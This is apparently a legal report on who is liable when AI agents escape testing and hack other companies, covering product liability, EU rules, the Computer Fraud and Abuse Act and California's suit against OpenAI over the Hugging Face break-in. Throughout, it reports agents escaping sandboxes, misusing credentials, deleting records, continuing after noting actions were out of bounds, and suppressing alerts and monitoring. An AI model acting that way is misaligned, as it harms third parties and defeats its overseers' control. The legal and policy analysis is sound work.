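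Some courts judge a design by what its buyers expect, which can be a poor standard for protecting strangers. After the Oklahoma City bombing, a court dismissed a claim against a fertiliser maker partly because the plaintiff could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. A security company might similarly expect an agent to be good at breaking into computer systems, but meeting that expectation would not make the agent safe for anyone else.

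#### Why an unreleased model may not count

Even if every court agreed that AI models are products, the requirement of a commercial sale or distribution would probably exclude OpenAI's unreleased prototype. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, but that may not help the victim much, because the copies in the attack were OpenAI's own. A carmaker that crashes a modified car during its own test has not sold that car, even if it sells the same model to the public. Anthropic's tests with Irregular are slightly different because an outside company built them, but letting an evaluator test a model is not obviously a commercial distribution either.

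Courts could expand the rules to cover internal use. Ramakrishnan warns that this might have unwanted effects, because product liability usually reaches every business in the chain of distribution. A rule that treated non-commercial transfers as distribution might make a hobbyist liable for building an app on somebody else's defective model.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), another model state bill, would resolve some of the uncertainty about released models. According to the institute's summary (2026), the frontier developer would normally count as the manufacturer and could never defend itself by saying that the AI acted on its own.

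### Charging for a disaster that has not happened

Strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm it causes, but no developer could pay for a catastrophe. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, therefore proposes that if a small accident reveals that a developer had also risked a disaster, the court should add punitive damages for that risk.

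Suppose that one careless decision creates two risks. All the figures here are invented.

| Risk | Chance | Loss | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small accident | 1% | $10 million | $100,000 |
| Catastrophe | One in a million | $1 trillion | $1 million |

The total expected loss is $1.1 million, so a precaution that costs $500,000 and removes both risks is worth buying. But no court could collect $1 trillion after a catastrophe, and a developer that expects to pay only for small accidents would reduce its expected liability by just $100,000 if it bought the precaution.

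Under Weil's approach, courts would recover the missing $1 million through the cases that do reach them. Since a small accident happens only 1% of the time, the extra charge must be $1 million ÷ 0.01, or $100 million per case. With compensation, the developer would owe $110 million after each small accident. Its expected payment would be 1% of that, or $1.1 million, so it would now buy the precaution.

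This approach has a weakness. Using the same figures, suppose a $50,000 fix prevents all the small accidents but none of the catastrophes. The developer saves $1.1 million in expected payments, although the fix reduces society's expected loss by only $100,000. The catastrophic risk remains, and no case ever reaches court.

Weil recognises this problem. He would allow the extra damages only if the most cost-effective ways of reducing the small harm would also tend to reduce the catastrophic risk. He also accepts that liability can deter only disasters associated with smaller, more likely accidents. If a model behaved well until it caused a catastrophe, courts would never have had a chance to impose the extra damages.

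Fairness is another problem. A company that caused $10 million of harm would pay $110 million, mostly for a catastrophe that did not happen. A good reply is that the company did expose other people to the risk and would otherwise never pay for it. The size of the charge is harder to defend, because nobody has the data to settle disagreements about the chance of catastrophe. If one expert put it at one in a million and another at one in 100,000, the first estimate would produce a charge of $100 million and the second a charge of $1 billion. Giving all the money to one plaintiff would also be strange, so Weil suggests paying part of it into an AI safety fund.

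American law would also need to change. California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud, which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the hypothetical award is ten times. In 2007 it ruled that juries cannot punish a company directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit. A charge based on the danger to everyone else would face a serious constitutional challenge, even if a state legislature approved it.

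Insolvency also limits the charge's effect, since a possible bill of $110 million deters a company with $50 million in assets no more than a bill of $50 million would. Weil would require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. Even so, the charge would be most effective against the richest companies, and smaller ones might take greater risks.

Weil's proposal could also slow safety testing, because a $100 million charge would give developers a much stronger reason to avoid lawsuits by running fewer tests. A court should subtract the risk that a test prevents from the risk it creates. If the test made a catastrophe less likely overall, the extra charge should be zero, although the developer should still compensate anyone hacked during the test. That calculation would need another estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, but a developer could offer some evidence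 if it had records of the dangers its earlier tests uncovered.

### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether a customer downloads it or uses it online. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under a 1985 directive. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity.

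The victim has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can consider the product's ability to keep learning and its effects on other connected products. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by its later updates or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

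The directive helps victims get evidence. Once a victim has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer does not disclose the evidence as ordered.
- The product broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that the victim suffered.
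- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the court must also presume a defect or causal link that the victim shows is likely. This would help in a case about an AI model whose behaviour even its developer can't fully explain. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

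Hugging Face would still have no claim under the directive, because only individuals can claim. They can recover compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, data used for professional purposes, and purely financial loss. A leak of personal data does not count as destruction or corruption, although the victim may have a claim under data protection law.

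If a released agent deleted a person's family photographs and a company's customer records in the same attack, the person could claim the cost of recovering the photographs, but the company could not claim for its records.

The new directive also does not solve the problem of unreleased models. A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that it did not place the product on the market. It can usually defend itself, too, by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though EU countries may restrict this defence. A developer with records of unusual agent behaviour would find it hard to prove that the defect was undiscoverable.

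Companies that fall outside the directive must rely on national law, which usually requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal left a large gap in protection for businesses with professional data and mostly financial losses, like those harmed by AI agents in 2026.

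### Two proposals in Congress

Representative Lori Trahan released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would hold developers responsible for harm that their agents cause even if they took reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, adds that it would reduce the difficulty third parties have in suing, which is the main problem for the victims of a break-in. The bill is only a discussion draft and still has to go through formal introduction, committees and votes in both chambers.

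The final wording will need to cover tests and internal use expressly. If it applies only to agents that a developer has sold or released, it will repeat the main gap in product liability. It should also specify whether victims can recover purely financial losses. If they can't, a right to sue without proving carelessness will be of little use to a company that has lost only money.

A separate Senate bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, so liability would still depend on a kind of carelessness.

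The AI LEAD Act is further along than Trahan's draft but responds to different harms. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it on 29 September 2025 as S. 2937. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Hawley's office, Durbin presents it mainly as protection for children and other people who use chatbots. The bill would classify AI systems as products and allow claims for unsafe design, failure to warn, broken promises about a product, and unreasonably dangerous defects. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that the last of these covers defects present when the developer deploys the system. That wording suits chatbots but would be hard to apply to a prototype being tested.

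Under the proposed federal bill, businesses that deploy AI could also be liable if they modified or misused it. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), these businesses could ask a court to dismiss the claim against them if the developer was available and able to pay. The bill would override state law only where the two conflict.

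The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary says the act would apply to any lawsuit begun after its enactment, even if the harm happened earlier. A victim of a 2026 incident could therefore use it if the claim otherwise qualified and was still within the time limit. Neither chamber is known to have voted on the bill, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

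## Whether an AI agent's break-in is a crime

A person who did what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face could expect criminal charges. In the United States, the obvious law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), which applies to companies as well as people. But its main offences require that somebody intended the access, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended this break-in or knew about it while it was happening. No prosecutor is known to have charged a developer over any of the 2026 incidents.

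### The offences

The CFAA protects nearly every computer connected to the internet. Four of its offences come closest to fitting an agent's break-in:

| Offence | Conduct | State of mind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 1030(a)(2) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information | Intends the access |
| Section 1030(a)(5)(A) | Sending a program, code or command that damages a computer | Knows of the sending and intends the damage |
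| Section 1030(a)(5)(B) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage | Intends the access and is reckless about the damage |
| Section 1030(a)(5)(C) | Accessing a computer without authorisation and causing damage and loss | Intends the access; no state of mind required for the damage |

"Damage" means impairing data, a program or a system, so copying a private file is usually not damage, though it is obtaining information. Claude Opus 4.7 caused damage when it deleted a company's records. Someone is reckless if they knowingly take a serious risk.

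Three of the four offences require intentional access, and the fourth requires intentional damage, which is even harder to prove here. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the offence of obtaining information, and the Senate committee responsible explained that it did not want to punish people for mistaken or careless access.

### Whose intention counts

Many of the agents at Hugging Face wrote in their reasoning that it was out of bounds, and carried on. Those notes would be strong evidence of guilt if a person had written them. But a company is normally guilty of a federal crime only if an employee or other human representative committed it in the course of their work, at least partly for the company's benefit. An AI agent is not a legal person, so courts have no recognised way to treat its reasoning as a company's intention.

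Prosecutors can't easily avoid this problem by charging the staff as accomplices. Just Security distinguishes the person who commits a crime from those who assist, encourage or conspire with them. If no person committed the hacking, the staff had nobody to assist.

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) sorts cases by how much the user directed the agent. A user who orders an agent to break in is guilty, because the agent is only a tool. Cases with vague instructions are harder. The clerk who told a bookkeeping agent to get a refund "whatever it takes" did not mention anyone's password, and the law firm thinks a court might ask whether unauthorised access was a sufficiently foreseeable result. That sounds more like a test for negligence than for intention. A prosecutor would have a stronger case with proof that the clerk had seen the agent use other people's passwords before and was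 happy for it to do so again.

Cases are hardest to prosecute when the agent did something that neither its developer nor its operator anticipated. The Hugging Face case mostly fits this description, though OpenAI's earlier warnings weaken its position.

Anthropic's break-ins are slightly different, because people did instruct Claude to attack something, but they believed the target was a simulation. The Justice Department's policy requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant was aware of the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). A locksmith who opens the wrong house by mistake is careless but is not a burglar. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but nobody at Anthropic did.

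Prosecutors could try to combine what different employees knew. In 1987 a federal appeals court let a jury do this in a case against a bank that had failed to report large cash transactions, although other courts have been wary of the idea. OpenAI's staff collectively knew about message boards, an escape to the internet and a misused credential, but they did not know about the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after it ended.

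### The argument from recklessness

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a prosecutor could still make a plausible case under section 1030(a)(5)(B), because running a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some route to the internet could amount to recklessness.

An AI agent's break-in could be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), but the offence requires intentional access and recklessness about the damage. Two precedents support liability for unintended damage where the defendant intended the access. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program that spread through university and military computers and disabled many of them. He wrote it to get into other people's computers, and an appeals court upheld his conviction even though he had not wanted to cause damage. In 2021 a court in Georgia let a car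 owner sue Porsche under the CFAA over the unintended effects of a remote software update that Porsche had chosen to send to the car. OpenAI did not intend the access or the damage, so these cases don't resolve the difficulty of meeting the access requirement.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, along with the risks they considered and who approved it. This is good practice, and it would help a company that had chosen sensible precautions, but it would hurt one that identified a serious risk and did nothing. The record would show that the company knew of the risk, which recklessness requires.

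### Does knowing about the risk mean knowing about the break-in?

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued for treating the attack as a crime when he testified on 30 September 2026 to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Republican. Ohm said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the long reports on the OpenAI incident would make them "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

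Ohm is right about the conduct, but replacing the agents with employees adds the human intention that a prosecutor would be missing. Ohm seems to accept this. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he saw a place for criminal law but said the need to prove intent could limit it, and that he also pointed senators to state tort law and consumer protection.

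His comparison works better as a reason to change the law. If 700 employees had joined the attack, each one's conduct could have made OpenAI criminally liable. A company that gives the work to agents can unintentionally avoid most of that risk.

Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute. Kiran Raj, another former department official, told Tucker that it would be a "pretty big stretch" to say the companies intended the attacks. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, was more open to prosecution. He said the department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and would have to decide whether to make an example of one.

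Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company whose model broke in could say it did not know its models could do this, so another break-in would be "at a minimum knowing".

This argument is strong in a negligence case but much weaker under the CFAA. Suppose each test run has a one-in-10,000 chance of ending in a break-in (an invented figure). A developer that does 50,000 independent runs can be more than 99% sure of at least one break-in. It still doesn't know which agent will break in, when, or to whose system, and it may be trying hard to prevent any break-in. A construction company that builds enough towers can be almost sure that a worker will eventually die, but nobody would say the company intended the death.

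But if engineers see an agent inside a particular company's system and leave it running, a jury could easily find that they intended the access to continue. An agent's use of a Hugging Face user's exposed credential on 13 May could matter for this reason. A prosecutor would want to know who at OpenAI saw the record of that use before July and what they did about it.

Wilful blindness is another possible route. Courts can treat a defendant who deliberately avoided finding out a fact as having known it, and Alston & Bird suggests this could apply to a company that avoids asking how its agents get results. The Supreme Court set a high standard in 2011, requiring that the defendant believe the fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. OpenAI's failure to monitor its agents' reasoning looks more like an oversight than a plan to stay ignorant. A developer that switched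 off its monitoring because it kept finding break-ins would be much more likely to meet the standard. Even then, wilful blindness substitutes for knowledge, and a court might hold that it does not prove intention.

### The victim's claim

The CFAA also lets victims sue, usually only if they have at least $5,000 of loss within a year. That threshold was already in the 2007 text reproduced in Legal Information Institute's *18 USC 1030*. Loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an attack, assessing the damage and restoring systems. At an assumed $100 an hour each, three engineers would reach the threshold in just over two working days, so Hugging Face would have met it easily.

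This is attractive to a hacked company because negligence law may not compensate it for its staff's time. The threshold could still exclude some victims. Claude Mythos 5's malicious package ran on 15 systems, and some of their owners may have lost only a few hundred dollars. The federal government can add up losses from related attacks on different computers when it prosecutes, but private plaintiffs generally cannot.

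The bigger problem is that a victim can sue only over a violation of the Act, and so must prove the same state of mind as a prosecutor would, though to a lower standard of proof. The Act also expressly rules out claims for negligently designed software, so a victim who can prove only carelessness should sue for negligence instead. Any claim under the Act must begin within two years of the attack or of discovering the damage.

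Courts have begun to apply the Act to AI agents in a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser shops for its users. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' password-protected accounts. A judge found that Amazon would probably win on some of its claims and ordered Perplexity to stop, but the order was on hold in July while an appeals court considered the case. Kerr (2026), in *AI Agents and the CFAA*, says the basic issue is whether an AI company commits a hacking crime when a user wants its agent on Amazon and Amazon does not.

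The Perplexity case is a limited guide to break-ins during tests, because Perplexity knew where its agent was going and disputed whether it needed Amazon's permission. OpenAI plainly had no permission to enter Hugging Face's servers, but it did not know its agents were there.

LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm wants Congress to let consumers sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent carries out a cyberattack. Victims can already sue over a CFAA violation, so the change would help most if it removed the need to prove that a person intended the attack. It should also cover businesses, which were the main victims in 2026.

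### The federal response so far

On 2 June 2026, a few weeks before the Hugging Face attack, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It directs the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. The order does not change what counts as illegal, so it adds little to a case in which nobody intended the access.

Hugging Face told law enforcement about the attack in July, but by 24 September the FBI had not publicly announced an investigation into any of the incidents, according to Tucker. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, told Hawley that the bureau should go after people who create models in order to commit crimes. That description would exclude all the developers in this report's opening table. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said the Justice Department would investigate anyone in AI who broke criminal law.

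The White House took a firmer tone in October, after Anthropic disclosed the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Its Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair the harm, Stanciuc reports, and said it would not tolerate late notification. Such a warning does not replace a law that sets a deadline or a penalty.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the CFAA itself. Their bill has separate standards for the people who run agents and the companies that build them, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report:

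- **Operators** would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking.
- **Developers** would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that their agent was capable of it.

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could enforce the Act against operators and developers, including those who attempt or conspire to hack. State officials normally enforce federal law through civil suits, so it would be unusual for them to bring federal criminal charges. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

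The developer standard would make the Hugging Face case far easier to prosecute. OpenAI was testing hacking skill, so it knew that its models might be able to hack. The trial would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable, much like a negligence case, but prosecutors would need proof beyond reasonable doubt. Hawley told the subcommittee that the bill covers "reckless" design, but "should have known" is a lower standard than recklessness because it includes developers that never thought about the danger. Congress has occasionally made carelessness a crime, as it did for water pollution, but prison is a severe punishment for a developer that misjudged how secure its sandbox was.

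The bill could also discourage useful tests, because a prosecutor might treat removing a model's filters for a test as a failure to use reasonable safeguards. Congress could prevent this by stating that containment counts as a safeguard, and by protecting tests that run on isolated machines with monitoring and someone ready to stop them. It should not exempt all security tests, because most of the serious break-ins of 2026 happened during such tests.

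The bill might discourage disclosure more than testing. OpenAI published a long account of its failures in August, when the risk of prosecution was low. Under the bill, the same account could serve almost as a confession, and engineers might refuse to speak to investigators. Limiting criminal penalties to recklessness, and using civil liability for ordinary carelessness, would reduce this problem without leaving victims unprotected.

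Bailey's more general concern is that hacking law is supposed to be neutral about technology, but the bill would treat a company whose AI agent escaped from a laboratory more harshly than one that was just as careless with an ordinary computer worm. Congress could instead make it a crime to recklessly run any software that breaks into other people's systems. Such a law would still apply mostly to AI, since few other programs choose their own targets, and it would not need a definition of "AI agent" that might soon be out of date.

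Hawley's office announced the bill on 1 October, according to Targeted News Service. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that day that the senators had introduced it, but LaCasse wrote a day later that they planned to introduce it. Neither chamber is known to have voted on it, and it faces the same January deadline as the AI LEAD Act.

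### The same facts in the United Kingdom

British prosecutors would have a similar problem. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offence by causing a computer to do something, intending to access a program or data and knowing that the access is unauthorised. A more serious offence covers recklessly impairing a computer, but it also requires the person to know that their act is unauthorised. An engineer who starts a test on the company's own machines, believing they are closed off, probably lacks that knowledge.

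HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) finds the attacker's legal position less clear than the victim's. Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap in the Act and asks whether Parliament should make it an offence to release a dangerous system negligently or recklessly. As with Ramakrishnan's proposed duty, "release" would have to include testing for the offence to apply to a break-in during a test.

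## Lawsuits and investigations by state attorneys general

A state attorney general can sue a company for endangering or misleading the public without proving criminal intent or having lost money. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed such a suit against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that this appears to be the first state lawsuit about the incident.

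The state relies on two very general laws. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which the nonprofit LASST also used in its September suit. The other is public nuisance law, which lets a state stop unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as when a factory's smoke drifts over a town.

### What California alleges

California Attorney General Bonta's main factual claim is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In his complaint, he also alleges that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and that it deliberately removes its models' protections during experiments. OpenAI has published many of the facts behind the foreseeability claim, so much of the argument will be over what it should have concluded from them.

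The state also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Ignoring a sign is much worse than missing one. The state's best example of an ignored sign is the alert of 27 June, after which staff let the test continue. The message board that managers misunderstood in July looks more like a missed sign.

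According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. OpenAI's technical report is slightly more favorable to the company, because in that account OpenAI's own alarm started the search. In both accounts, OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening.

Bonta says OpenAI also broke its own policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) names one of them, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published safety rules, which the state says called for continuous and robust monitoring. The monitoring claim is one of the state's better points, because OpenAI has acknowledged that nobody was monitoring the agents' written reasoning.

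OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

The figure of 80 escapes is hard to interpret without a list of them. The complaint mentions attacks on databases of widely used code, on public information websites and on foreign government databases holding health information, but the 80 may include much milder events. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a case that OpenAI disclosed in July, in which an unreleased model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. That is worrying, but much less serious than taking over 41 servers.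 It would also help to know how many tests OpenAI ran, since 80 escapes in a thousand runs would suggest a much worse sandbox than 80 in ten million.

### Unfair competition

The state can win under the Unfair Competition Law by proving that a practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent.

A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law. The state's anti-hacking statute is an obvious candidate, but it requires knowledge, which is also the weak point in LASST's suit. Courts have defined "unfair" in several ways. One common test weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness, so a claim under that test is close to a negligence claim.

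A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive members of the public. The state need not prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone believed its statements. But courts disregard vague boasts, so the case depends heavily on OpenAI's exact words. "We take safety seriously" would almost certainly be too vague, but a promise to monitor every test continuously would be specific enough to check, and it would be false. The introduction to the complaint only paraphrases OpenAI's assurances of strict control and constant oversight. If the original statements were as definite as the paraphrase, the state has a good claim.

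In 2002 the California Supreme Court held that the state's consumer laws could cover Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories, even though the statements concerned how the shoes were made rather than the shoes themselves. Nike settled the following year. The ruling would help the state if OpenAI argued that people subscribe to ChatGPT for what it does and hardly care how the company tests its prototypes. OpenAI's statements about its laboratory are similar to Nike's, and a business deciding whether to trust OpenAI with its data might reasonably care about them.

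### Public nuisance

In California, a public nuisance must be a substantial and unreasonable interference that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The Hugging Face attack does not easily fit this definition. The victim was a private company, which found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua. Courts also distinguish a public right from a private right that many people have, so burglars who rob a hundred shops have not necessarily created a public nuisance.

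Bonta responds that the danger itself is the nuisance. According to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), he argues that OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. The complaint extends the threat to any computer or network connected to the internet. This argument has some merit, since courts have long been willing to treat gunpowder stored near houses as a nuisance before it explodes. But a judge can estimate how far an explosion would reach more confidently than anyone can predict which systems an escaped agent would attack. The foreign health databases show that the danger is broad, but their users are not a Californian community.

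States and cities have tried to use nuisance law against several industries, with mixed results:

| Case | Result | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lead paint, Rhode Island, 2008 | The state's top court overturned a verdict against paint makers | No public right was at stake, and the makers did not control the paint when it did harm |
| Lead paint, California, 2017 | An appeals court upheld liability for older homes; the companies settled for $305 million in 2019 | The companies had promoted the paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous |
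| Opioids, Oklahoma, 2021 | The state's top court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson | Nuisance law did not cover making and selling a legal product |
| Opioids, California, 2021 | A trial judge ruled for four groups of drug makers | The plaintiffs had not proved that misleading marketing led to improper prescriptions |
| Opioids, San Francisco, 2022 | A federal judge held the pharmacy chain Walgreens liable; it settled for $230 million in 2023 | Its pharmacies had filled suspicious prescriptions without proper checks |
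| Vaping, 2023 | Juul, an e-cigarette maker, agreed to pay $462 million to California, five other states and Washington, DC | The parties settled, so no court decided the claims |

The defence that worked best in these cases was that the company had sold its product and no longer controlled it, as with the paint makers in Rhode Island and Johnson & Johnson in Oklahoma. OpenAI can't use that defence because it was running the agents itself, on its own computers. California is also one of the more favourable states for such claims, and the Walgreens case is a fairly close match because it too involved a company that failed to act on warnings in its own operations.

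The state's difficulty is the size and duration of the harm. Lead paint poisoned children and opioids killed hundreds of thousands of people, while the agents at Hugging Face injured nobody. The paint was also still on the walls, so a judge could order its removal, whereas the break-in ended on 13 July. Bonta therefore has to persuade the court that the nuisance is the way OpenAI runs its tests, and that it still runs them that way. This claim depends on the 80 incidents, so the state will need details of them.

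The unfair competition claim looks safer than the nuisance claim. The nuisance claim stretches the law further, though a California judge might well let it go to trial.

### Why not SB 53?

The complaint's title page cites the two general laws but not SB 53. SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the suit because the state's emergency office had already decided that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in. Bonta could still have argued that OpenAI broke its own safety framework, which is a separate violation of SB 53.

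A company that writes its own safety rules can often find a reading under which it followed them. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that its framework did not require the safeguards in question because the model had not shown that it could work autonomously over long periods (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI has also said it has no definitive way of measuring that ability. It is harder for a company to use this kind of defense against a claim that it misled the public, because the test is how the public would understand its words.

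SB 53 also provides only for penalties, whereas the general laws allow a judge to order a company to change its practices. The general laws may be safer from federal interference, too. In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and a consumer statute that applies to every business is harder to challenge than a law about frontier models.

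### What the state wants

Bonta has asked for an injunction against the alleged unlawful practices, an order to remove the nuisance, civil penalties, restitution, and the surrender of any profits from the violations. The penalties would be $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants.

The total depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 losses of control counts as one, the maximum is 80 × $2,500 × 2, or $400,000, which is less than the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If the court instead counts each time OpenAI showed a Californian a misleading statement, 100,000 violations (an invented figure) would bring the maximum to $500 million. A California appeals court accepted this way of counting in 2022, when it upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation.

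It is less clear what profits OpenAI would have to surrender, because the company never sold the prototype that did most of the damage. The state could argue that misleading safety assurances helped sell ChatGPT, but it would have to work out how much of the revenue came from people who cared about those assurances.

A court order changing how OpenAI runs its tests would probably do the most good. A judge could require OpenAI to run hacking tests on disconnected machines, monitor the tests, and let an outside expert check that it complies. The order would have to be precise enough to enforce but flexible enough to still apply after several generations of models, and judges have little experience writing such orders for AI laboratories.

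### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour.

The first point is politically fair. Anthropic, Google and Meta are also based in California, and their models broke into other companies too. Johnson (2026) adds in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. But OpenAI can't escape liability by pointing to other companies' conduct. Its case was also legally more serious than the others because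 it involved hundreds of agents and a restart after a serious warning.

The reports may help OpenAI avoid an injunction by convincing a judge that it has already fixed the problem, but they are a weaker defence against the claim of deception because they don't change whether its statements before July were true. Bonta has tried to counter the argument against an injunction with OpenAI's more recent publications. According to the Associated Press, he cites its October disclosure that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Publishing these findings has made OpenAI look worse in court, at least for now.

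Bonta also told reporters, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). State law already bars OpenAI from using the agents' autonomy as a defence.

Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), but as of early December there is no public sign of a ruling or a formal response from OpenAI. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint, so OpenAI's response may not be due until mid-December or later. OpenAI could first file a demurrer, which asks the judge to dismiss a case because the alleged facts, even if true, do not break the law.

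### The subpoenas and the promises of 2025

California opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. It sued 47 days later, alleging that OpenAI had "failed to substantially comply". According to the complaint, OpenAI supplied public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Pusateri says OpenAI has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to.

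Companies often negotiate over a broad subpoena for months, and OpenAI may have had legitimate concerns about legal privilege and trade secrets. Still, it is hard to see why OpenAI could tell the state that there were more than 80 incidents but not describe each one. The state could have asked a judge to enforce the subpoena, but by suing, it gained the right to demand documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath. OpenAI may therefore end up handing over more than it withheld.

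In October 2025, when OpenAI was restructuring its business, Bonta announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had obtained concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, describes a binding agreement that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security.

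These promises could help the state, because OpenAI made them directly to the official who is now suing it. But a promise to prioritise safety is vague, and the committee's best-known power, to stop a model's release, is of little use against a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The agreement is also slightly embarrassing for Bonta, who accepted it less than a year before the attack.

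### Other states

The Attorneys General of 15 states (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 3 August, calling the company's failure to ensure safety "an imminent risk of substantial harm". The group, led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect whistleblowers, and stop the tests that led to the hacking until it can show that it runs them responsibly. All 15 signatories are Republicans and Bonta is a Democrat, so officials from both parties have raised concerns about the attack.

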